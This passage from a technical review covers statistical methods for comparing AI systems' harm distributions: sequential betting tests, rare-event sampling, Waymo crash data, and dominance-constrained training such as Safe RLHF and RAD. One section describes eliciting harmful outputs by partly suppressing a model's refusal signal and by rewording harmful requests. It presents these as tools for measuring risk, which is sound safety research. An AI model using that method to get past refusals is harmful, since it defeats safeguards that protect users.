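To establish dominance with two such bands, the evaluator checks where they don't overlap. At 10,000 responses each, the bands separate only where the gap is more than 2.7 points. A's gap above cost 0 is 4 points, which is enough, but its gap above cost 1 is only 1.5. Separating the systems at the top threshold, where the gap is 0.2 points, would take about 1.8 million responses from each, or 150 times as many as separate tests need. Bands display a whole curve and its uncertainty well, but a safety case about rare harm should rely on tests at individual thresholds.

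If none of n sampled responses has a severe outcome, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of severe outcomes is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" holds because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no severe outcomes in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. A thousand responses without a severe outcome therefore show that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such responses.

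### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

These calculations assume that the evaluator chooses the sample size in advance and looks at the results once. In practice, people check results as they arrive and are tempted to stop as soon as the results look convincing, but each extra look adds another chance of a false rejection. Arnold and colleagues simulated three standard resampling tests under continuous monitoring, and the error rates of all three soon exceeded the nominal 5% and kept rising.

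Their alternative treats testing as a betting game. Take the null of dominance for B against R. A sceptic who doubts it starts with one unit of money and watches pairs of outcomes, one from each system. Before each pair, the sceptic stakes a share λ of their wealth on a threshold t:

- If B's cost is above t and R's isn't, wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ.
- If R's cost is above t and B's isn't, wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ.
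- Otherwise nothing changes.

If the null is true, B exceeds t no more often than R does, so the sceptic can't expect to gain on any bet. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore look after every pair, stop at any time, and reject the null if wealth has reached 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null however long the monitoring lasts.

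The sceptic doesn't know in advance where B is worse, so they spread the money across thresholds and shift it toward those where earlier data suggest a violation. The best stake at a threshold depends on how often each system exceeds it alone. If those probabilities are p for B and q for R, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest is

λ = (p − q)/(p + q).

At the top threshold, if the outcomes in a pair are independent, p is 7.96 and q is 4.96 per 1,000 pairs, which gives a stake of 0.23. A sceptic who knew this threshold and stake from the start would need about 8,500 pairs on average to reach 20. In practice, the sceptic has to learn both from the data, which takes longer.

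Being able to stop early seems to add little to the number of pairs a test needs. In one simulation, the betting test needed 117 pairs on average to reject a false null, and the best of the standard tests needed 126. Sequential tests built from confidence bands needed far more in the same setting, between 390 and 3,800 pairs.

Arnold and colleagues also used the method to test a belief held by many baseball managers, that a pitcher does worse the third time he faces a batter in a game. They graded each turn at bat on five levels, from an out to a home run, and compared first and third encounters for the pitcher Blake Snell. Like harm grades, these outcomes have a clear order but no agreed weights. The sceptic's wealth passed 10 after about 300 pairs and 100 after about 500, which is strong evidence that batters had some advantage the third time.

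The guarantee assumes that the pairs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The two outcomes within a pair may depend on each other, so the evaluator can run both systems on the same prompt. But if the mix of prompts changes during monitoring, the basic guarantee no longer applies.

Rejecting the null of dominance makes a good alarm after release, because it shows that the new system is worse somewhere. Approval needs the opposite test, which Arnold and colleagues call affirming dominance. No single bet can do this in general. Their reason is easiest to see with a three-grade example:

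| Responses per 1,000 | Low cost | Middle cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| System 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| System 2 | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Half of each | 300 | 500 | 200 |

Systems 1 and 2 are each incomparable with the reference, but a system that behaves like each of them half the time is stochastically smaller than the reference. A valid bet against non-dominance must have no expected gain when dominance fails, so it has no expected gain against system 1 or system 2. Its expected gain against the mixture is the average of those two, so it has none there either, even though the mixture is safer than the reference.

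On a graded scale, the evaluator keeps a separate account for each threshold, betting in each that the reference is worse at that threshold, and declares dominance only when every account holds at least 20. If the new system is no safer at some threshold, the account for that threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For A against R, the account for the top threshold is again the slowest. With the best stake known in advance, it needs about 11,800 pairs on average to reach 20, close to the 12,300 needed by a test with a fixed sample size.

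For outcomes on a continuous scale, Arnold and colleagues test only restricted dominance, which is dominance over a stated range. They use confidence bands that stay valid at every sample size, and they conclude dominance once the bands separate over the whole range. This works only if the true curves are at least some minimum distance apart throughout that range. Weaker relations, such as almost stochastic dominance, would be easier to establish, but powerful tests for them that also allow stopping at any sample size remain an open problem.

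### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Better statistics can't do much when severe outputs rarely appear in the sample. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single response per prompt can miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark without trying to bypass refusals. They sampled 10,000 responses to each request and had a judge model score them.

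| Model | Requests with a harmful response: one most-likely response | Requests with a harmful response: 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had done so for more.

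Ten thousand samples per prompt is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead use *importance sampling*, a standard method for rare events. They build an unsafe version of the model, sample from that, and then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of response x under the real model, q(x) its probability under the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

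(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

A harmful response that the unsafe version produces 1,000 times as often as the real model counts as one thousandth of a harmful response. The estimate is right on average for any unsafe version that can produce every response the real model can. But if the two models differ too much, a few responses with very large weights can account for most of the sum.

To keep the unsafe model close to the real one, Angell and colleagues only partly weaken the internal signal associated with refusal, and they blend the two models' word probabilities. They can also switch back to the real model after the first few words. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

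The estimates mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, an evaluator would see no harmful response 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed by more when the behaviour was rarer.

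The method's accuracy is less certain for the rarest outputs, because the ordinary sampling used to check it is also unreliable there. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful response on average, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose samples contained none. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check.

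To test for dominance, an evaluator can set h(x) to 1 whenever the cost is above t and repeat the estimate for each threshold t. This gives the exceedance curve for a single prompt. An overall curve also depends on which prompts are in the mix. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, and the rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's rate went from about 1 in a million to 19%. A few such prompts can account for most of the harm in a mix, and an evaluator who never tries them will miss that harm, however efficiently they sample responses.

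Angell and colleagues show that estimates for 30% of the reworded requests predict the worst rates among the other 70%. They split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question can end up in both groups. This makes the result better evidence about new wordings than about new topics. They acknowledge that the method needs access to the model's weights and depends on a fallible judge. They have tested it only on single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering.

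### Waymo's crash record by severity

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to be tested at several levels of crash severity. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The latest figures cover 271 million miles in five areas up to June 2026 and show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer with an airbag deployment (357 fewer). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer crashes with any injury.

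Dividing the number of avoided crashes by the percentage reduction gives the number expected from human drivers, and subtracting the avoided crashes from that gives Waymo's own count. The last column treats the human rate as exact and allows for chance in Waymo's count.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
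| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% | 80% |
| Airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 82% | 78% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 87% |

Waymo passes clearly in every row. Three events are enough in the last one because human drivers would have had about 58. (Airbags can deploy without injuring anyone, so the middle row is a separate measure and not a step between the other two.)

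The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research group funded by insurers, also found a large reduction. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Data from a single city provide much less evidence. Waymo's earlier figures, up to March 2026, were the first to include Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as expecting about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries from human drivers there and reporting none for its own cars. Two other comparisons for Atlanta were statistically significant, but this one can't be, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no such crash 30% of the time. By the rule of three, the data are compatible with a rate as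 high as 2.5 times the human one. On average across the five areas, human drivers have one of these crashes every 4.7 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive around 14 million miles without one for its record to be convincing, and Waymo had driven 8.6 million in Atlanta by the end of June.

Deaths raise the same problem for the whole fleet. The top category combines them with serious injuries, so the table doesn't show whether deaths alone have fallen. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect about three over Waymo's total distance. Even zero deaths would barely be a significant difference. The data therefore support restricted dominance up to serious injury, and a separate claim about deaths will need several times as many miles unless there are none.

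## Training a language model under a dominance constraint

The tests so far compare existing systems. A developer can also apply dominance earlier, by training a new model until its cost distribution improves on the reference's. The dominance test's four verdicts are too coarse to guide training, which needs a number that changes gradually as the model changes. The main attempt to train language models this way relaxes dominance to get such a number, but some models that are clearly worse than the reference satisfy the relaxed constraint.

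### Safe RLHF and the cap on average cost

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. An annotator who must pick one better response has to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators rank each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

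The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train the cost model. The rankings alone would determine only the differences between costs, as in any Bradley–Terry model, so the labels add a loss term that pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero.

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as maximizing the average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below 0. This is already a dominance constraint. It requires the model's cost to be stochastically smaller than or equal to a constant cost of 0, the strictest fixed curve that still allows all safe responses. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replace it with a cap on the average:

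maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ τ.

To enforce the cap on average cost, the model is trained on reward − λ × cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the cap and falls once it is below. None of the seven fixed values of λ tested, from 0.01 to 100, worked as well as adjusting it during training.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of such judgments, also shows the whole cost distribution moving toward lower costs after Safe RLHF. So a cap on the average can reduce costs over much of the distribution, but it doesn't have to, because the negative costs of safe responses can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which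 meets a cap of 0.

Most later work has kept the cap. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from the same capped problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test on prompts held back from training. Its method returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is at or below the cap, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The test accounts for sampling error, but it is still a test of average cost.

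### The quantile-gap surrogate

In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues proposed *Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance* (RAD), which replaces the cap with a constraint on the whole cost distribution. Dominance is only a partial order, so it gives a developer nothing to optimize when the current model and the reference are incomparable. They therefore relax it to a measure that has a value for every pair:

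D⁻ = ∫₀¹ (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))₊ dq.

This is the savings area from almost stochastic dominance, which counts only the levels where the new model is cheaper.

RAD then maximizes the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting far from the reference model, subject to

D⁻ ≥ κ.

The floor κ is a number that the developer chooses. The reference is the model as it stands before reinforcement learning begins.

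The constraint doesn't limit the violation D⁺, so a new model could have much higher costs than the reference at some levels and still pass, as long as its costs are sufficiently lower at others. The running example shows how much this allows when κ is 0.1 and there are two more candidates, G and R′. G gives 980 harmless responses per 1,000 and 20 with the worst outcome. R′ is the variant of R from earlier, with one fewer minor lapse per 1,000 responses.

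| System | Savings D⁻ | Violation D⁺ | Mean cost | Stochastically smaller than R | D⁻ ≥ 0.1 | Mean at least 0.1 below R's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.255 | 0 | 0.315 | yes | passes | passes |
| B | 0.205 | 0.120 | 0.485 | no | passes | fails |
| G | 0.170 | 0.600 | 1.000 | no | passes | fails |
| R′ | 0.001 | 0 | 0.569 | yes | fails | fails |

B meets the floor although it produces the worst outcome more often than R does. G also meets it, with four times as many worst outcomes as R and nearly twice the mean cost. R′ is safer than R under dominance but doesn't meet the floor, because it doesn't save enough. Meeting the floor is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance.

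The last column is a cap of the kind Safe RLHF uses, set at 0.47. It rejects both B and G. This follows from the earlier link between the two areas and the means:

D⁻ = (E[ref] − E[new]) + D⁺.

Since D⁺ is never negative, any model whose mean cost is at least κ below the reference's also has savings of at least κ. The floor on savings therefore accepts every model that the matching cap on mean cost accepts, and some others. When all quantiles count equally, RAD's constraint is looser than the mean-cost constraint it was meant to strengthen.

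### Quantile weights and the corollary

RAD can also weight the quantiles, so that gaps among the worst outcomes count for more. With a weight function w, the savings become

D⁻_w = ∫₀¹ w(q) (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))₊ dq.

Each choice of w corresponds to a risk measure ρ_w with the same weights, such as a spectral risk measure. Chittepu and colleagues train with seven choices of w, including uniform weights, CVaR weights and several that rise smoothly towards the worst outcomes.

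In the running example, whether B passes depends on the CVaR level. CVaR weights on the worst 10% of responses multiply every gap in that range by ten. All of the gaps between B and R lie there, so B's savings become 2.05, and it still passes at κ = 0.1. With weights on the worst 1%, only the last ten ranks in 1,000 count. B has a higher cost than R at three of them and the same cost at the other seven, so its savings are zero and it fails for any positive κ.

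The experiments use the worst 10% of responses. The smooth curves put even less weight on the extreme tail. The power variant, w(q) = 3q², gives the worst 1% about 3% of the total weight, and the linear variant, w(q) = 2q, gives them about 2%.

Constraining only a narrow tail has the same weakness as CVaR, which ignores everything outside the tail. A model that does serious harm in every response still meets the floor on the worst 1%, with savings of 20.

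Chittepu and colleagues support the weighted constraint with a corollary. If D⁻_w ≥ κ, then

ρ_w(new) ≤ ρ_w(ref) − κ + D⁺_w,

where D⁺_w is the violation under the same weights. If D⁺_w is zero, the risk measure falls by at least κ. They state this condition openly: the guarantee holds provided that "reverse violations vanish", meaning that the new model is nowhere costlier than the reference.

With uniform weights, this condition is the same as dominance. The corollary then gives a lower bound on the improvement for a model that is already stochastically smaller, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a model. Without the condition, the bound can be uninformative. For B at κ = 0.1, the bound is 0.57 − 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.59, which is above R's mean.

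The floor is also no stricter than a direct cap on the risk measure. The identity for the mean holds for any weights, so a model that lowers ρ_w by κ has weighted savings of at least κ. A developer who wants a lower CVaR could cap CVaR directly and get the guarantee without the extra condition.

Chittepu and colleagues say that in practice the violation shrinks during training and typically approaches zero. Their main results give only the difference between the two areas, so they don't show how large the remaining violation was.

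### Optimal transport and the policy gradient

To train on D⁻, a developer needs to know how it changes with the model's parameters. RAD splits this into two parts: how D⁻ changes with the model's cost quantiles, and how those quantiles change with the parameters.

Chittepu and colleagues first rewrite D⁻ as an *optimal transport* problem, which means finding the way to match the mass of one distribution to the mass of another with the smallest average penalty. The penalty for matching a new-model cost x with a reference cost y is (y − x)₊, and D⁻ is the smallest possible average. Suppose the new model's costs are 0 and 9 and the reference's are 0 and 10. Matching them in order of size gives penalties of 0 and 1, while matching 0 with 10 and 9 with 0 gives penalties of 10 and 0. Matching by rank always achieves the smallest average penalty, so the result agrees with the quantile formula.

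The best matching can change abruptly when two costs swap places. RAD smooths these changes by adding *entropic regularization*, a small bonus for spreading each cost's mass over several partners. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the smoothed problem by starting from a table of values e^{−charge/χ} and alternately rescaling the rows and columns until both have the right totals. The smoothed value approaches D⁻ as χ goes to zero, and χ is 0.01 in the experiments.

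For the second step, RAD samples responses, scores them with the cost model, and computes N quantiles q₁, …, q_N from the scores. The resulting update treats each response with cost c as if it had earned

reward + λ × Σᵢ gᵢ × 1(c ≤ qᵢ),

where the reward includes the penalty for drift, 1(c ≤ qᵢ) is 1 if the response costs no more than the i-th quantile and 0 otherwise, and gᵢ is the rate at which the savings grow as qᵢ falls. The multiplier λ rises while the savings are below κ, much as in Safe RLHF.

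The values of gᵢ show what the constraint encourages. Without smoothing, gᵢ is 1/N at levels where the new model is cheaper than the reference and 0 where it is costlier. If the model in training were B, with ties counted as no gap, the bonuses would be:

| Cost of the response | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus from the constraint | 0.085λ | 0.015λ | 0 | 0 |

A response with the worst outcome receives the same reward as one that does ordinary serious harm. The constraint therefore doesn't train B to reduce a cost of 50 to 10, the change that would remove its violation. Other parts of training may still help, since a network that learns to avoid minor lapses may also avoid disasters. Such generalization would explain why violations shrink in practice, but the constraint doesn't ensure it.

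A further approximation weakens the signal from the tail. The exact formula for how a quantile moves divides by the probability density of costs at that quantile, but RAD omits the density because it is unknown. Densities are usually low in the tail, so omitting them removes the large influence that the exact formula would give to rare, high costs.

The effect is clearest for a model whose costs are already lower than the reference's at every level, with uniform weights. The exact gradient would then be the gradient of the mean cost, so each response would lose credit in proportion to its cost. Under the approximation, a response's credit is λ times the share of responses whose costs are at least as high. A response at the 99th percentile gets 0.01λ and one at the 99.9th gets 0.001λ, whether the second response's cost is twice the first's or a thousand times as high. The update therefore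 depends mainly on the order of the costs, which is useful for learned costs, whose units mean little, but odd in a method meant to control catastrophic outcomes.

The quantiles are also rough estimates. RAD draws two responses per prompt and pools them across two processors before computing the quantiles. An outcome that occurs 5 times per 1,000 responses will be missing from many batches of a few hundred.

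### Constraints and penalties on violations

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński introduced optimization under dominance constraints in 2003, before it was used in language models. In the standard form given by Dentcheva and Yi, one minimizes an objective subject to the condition that the outcome dominates a benchmark. For costs, the benchmark would have to dominate the outcome, which means that D⁺ must be zero. A and R′ satisfy this condition, but B and G do not. The reference also satisfies it, so a developer who starts training from the reference begins with a model that meets the constraint.

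The condition can be impossible to satisfy. Dentcheva and Yi give the example of radiation therapy, where the ideal distribution of doses may be unattainable. They add a penalty to the objective, proportional to the distance between the current distribution and the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. Their formula is for second-order dominance. In terms of costs and the increasing convex order, the distance is the largest amount by which the new system's expected excess is above the reference's at any threshold. It is 0 for A and 0.12 for B, where the largest difference is at a threshold of 10. A large violation therefore makes the objective worse, whereas RAD adds no penalty for it.

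They concentrate on second-order dominance partly because it is easier to optimize. Suppose a plan costs 0 in one state of the world and 10 in another, equally likely, and a second plan does the reverse. Both have the same cost distribution as a reference that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, so both are acceptable. A half-and-half blend always costs 5, and first-order dominance cannot rank it against the reference. The set of acceptable plans is therefore not convex, which makes the search harder. Under second-order dominance, which for costs is the increasing convex order, the blend is acceptable. This advantage largely disappears with neural networks, because their outputs depend nonlinearly on their parameters, which makes the problem nonconvex anyway.

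Cen and colleagues object to a fixed reference because it gives the developer no reason to choose between two models that both satisfy the constraint and score equally on the objective, even if one dominates the other. Their method searches for a model that beats the current one by more than a small margin at every threshold in a chosen range, makes it the new reference, and repeats until it can't find another. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several objectives. Both methods measure the worst gap relative to the current model, so a large improvement at one threshold can't make up for a worse result at another.

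The language-model method most similar to RAD also penalizes violations of dominance. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduces Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), which trains a model on responses that annotators chose and responses that they rejected. AOT scores each response by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. It aims to make the scores of chosen responses dominate those of rejected ones. To do this, it sorts both lists of scores, subtracts the rejected score from the chosen score at each rank, and averages a loss over these differences. The loss is highest at ranks where the chosen score is lower, so the model learns most from the ranks where dominance fails.

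The choice of loss determines how heavily AOT weights violations. Melnyk and colleagues got the best results from log(1 + e^{−βx}), where x is the difference at a given rank and β is 0.01. At that setting, the loss is only about 2.7 times as steep at a violation of 100 as at a saving of 100. For much smaller differences, the loss is nearly a straight line, so AOT does little more than raise the difference between the two averages.

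AOT worked well for making models more useful. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions with GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.3% after training with AOT, up from 17.1%, while the best of three rival methods scored 27.7%. All the methods scored similarly on six other benchmarks. Performance also improved with larger batches, as expected if the sorted lists estimate quantiles. But AOT compares chosen with rejected responses, and a model can learn that distinction perfectly without becoming less harmful. Melnyk and colleagues say that the method is not enough to make a deployment safe.

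Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately enlarge a one-sided gap like RAD's. Their method infers what an expert values from records of the expert's behaviour. They train a policy to earn higher returns than the expert at some quantiles, while a reward model adjusts the rewards to shrink that advantage. The reward model limits the gap, and RAD has no component that does this. To train the policy, they replace the gap with a single risk measure, usually CVaR. They note that this is weaker than dominance, which would require an improvement on every risk measure of the same family.

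### RAD's experiments

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, using preference data from BeaverTails. They compared seven RAD variants with Safe RLHF and with the starting model, which had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. They set κ to 10. The starting model's average cost was close to 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a matching cap of −10. They repeated each training run with three random seeds.

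The table compares the variants with Safe RLHF. The two middle columns give the savings minus the violation, first with uniform weights and then with the variant's own weights. A positive number favours RAD. The first difference has the same sign as the difference in average cost, and the second has the same sign as the difference in the variant's own risk measure. The weights are not normalized, so the sizes of the differences can't be compared between the two columns. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs.

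| Weights | Safe responses | Difference, uniform weights | Difference, own weights | HarmBench: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% ± 10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | +56.61 ± 10.39 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% |
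| Wang | 96% ± 0 | +5.74 ± 5.00 | +27.91 ± 14.99 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | +9.45 ± 8.67 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | +8.18 ± 11.04 | +22.16 ± 10.04 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% |

The model trained with Safe RLHF gave safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting model. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently do better than both baselines, but two of the seven variants have a lower average than Safe RLHF. The difference between the uniform variant and Safe RLHF is within the spread between runs. The algebra suggests this result, since with uniform weights the constraint is a looser form of Safe RLHF's cap.

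The VaR variant differed most between runs. It targets a single quantile, the 90th percentile, which the implementation smooths into a bell curve with a width of 0.1, so most of the weight falls between the 80th and 100th percentiles.

The CVaR variant had the most safe responses, and its two differences have opposite signs. The negative difference means that its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, so its cost can't be stochastically smaller. The positive difference means that its average cost over the worst 10% was lower, so Safe RLHF's cost can't be stochastically smaller either, and the two distributions must cross. Both differences are several times their standard deviations, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The power variant's differences also have opposite signs, but they are too close to zero to support the same conclusion.

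In the published figures, the CVaR variant had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF over all responses but a lower one over the worst 10%, so its average over the other 90% must have been higher. At least 93% of each model's responses were safe, meaning that their costs were below zero. The other 90% were therefore all safe, and the CVaR variant's costs there were less negative on average. An evaluator who regards all safe responses as equally harmless could set their costs to zero, which would remove that part of the disagreement. Whether the variant would then dominate Safe RLHF depends on how costs are distributed within the worst 10%, which the averages don't show.

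This argument relies on zero being the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Chittepu and colleagues say they trained the cost model by following Safe RLHF's procedure, which uses safety labels to fix that boundary. But they also say they used the standard Bradley–Terry objective, which has no term for safety labels. If they left the labels out, the percentages of safe responses depend on an arbitrary zero point.

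Some variants gained safety but lost helpfulness. The reward model scored responses from the VaR, CVaR and linear variants as less helpful than Safe RLHF's more often than not, and scored those from the other four as about equally helpful.

The HarmBench comparison uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of the cost model. HarmBench is a set of prompts written to provoke harmful responses, and none of the models had trained on it. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini read two models' responses and chose the less harmful one. All seven variants beat the starting model, winning between 67% and 77% of comparisons, but Safe RLHF also won 68% against it.

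In head-to-head comparisons with Safe RLHF, the power and exponential variants did best, with win rates 8 to 10 percentage points above their loss rates. The CVaR variant led by less than 4 points, and its win and loss rates had standard deviations of 7 to 8 points. The VaR variant led by about 8 points, even though it had the fewest safe responses according to the cost model. Evidently the two judges rate some of the models differently, or the models behave differently on the two sets of prompts. Even a large lead in win rates would not establish dominance.

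The best case for RAD is that most variants with extra weight on the tail did somewhat better than Safe RLHF on both sets of prompts. The uniform variant, which differs from Safe RLHF mainly in using the dominance surrogate, did not. This suggests that the tail weights matter more than the surrogate. Testing this would require training a model with a direct cap on CVaR, or on another spectral risk measure, and comparing it with the matching RAD variant. Chittepu and colleagues didn't include such a baseline. In July 2026, the same group returned to the cap on average cost in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses the cap to choose among several responses the model has already generated.
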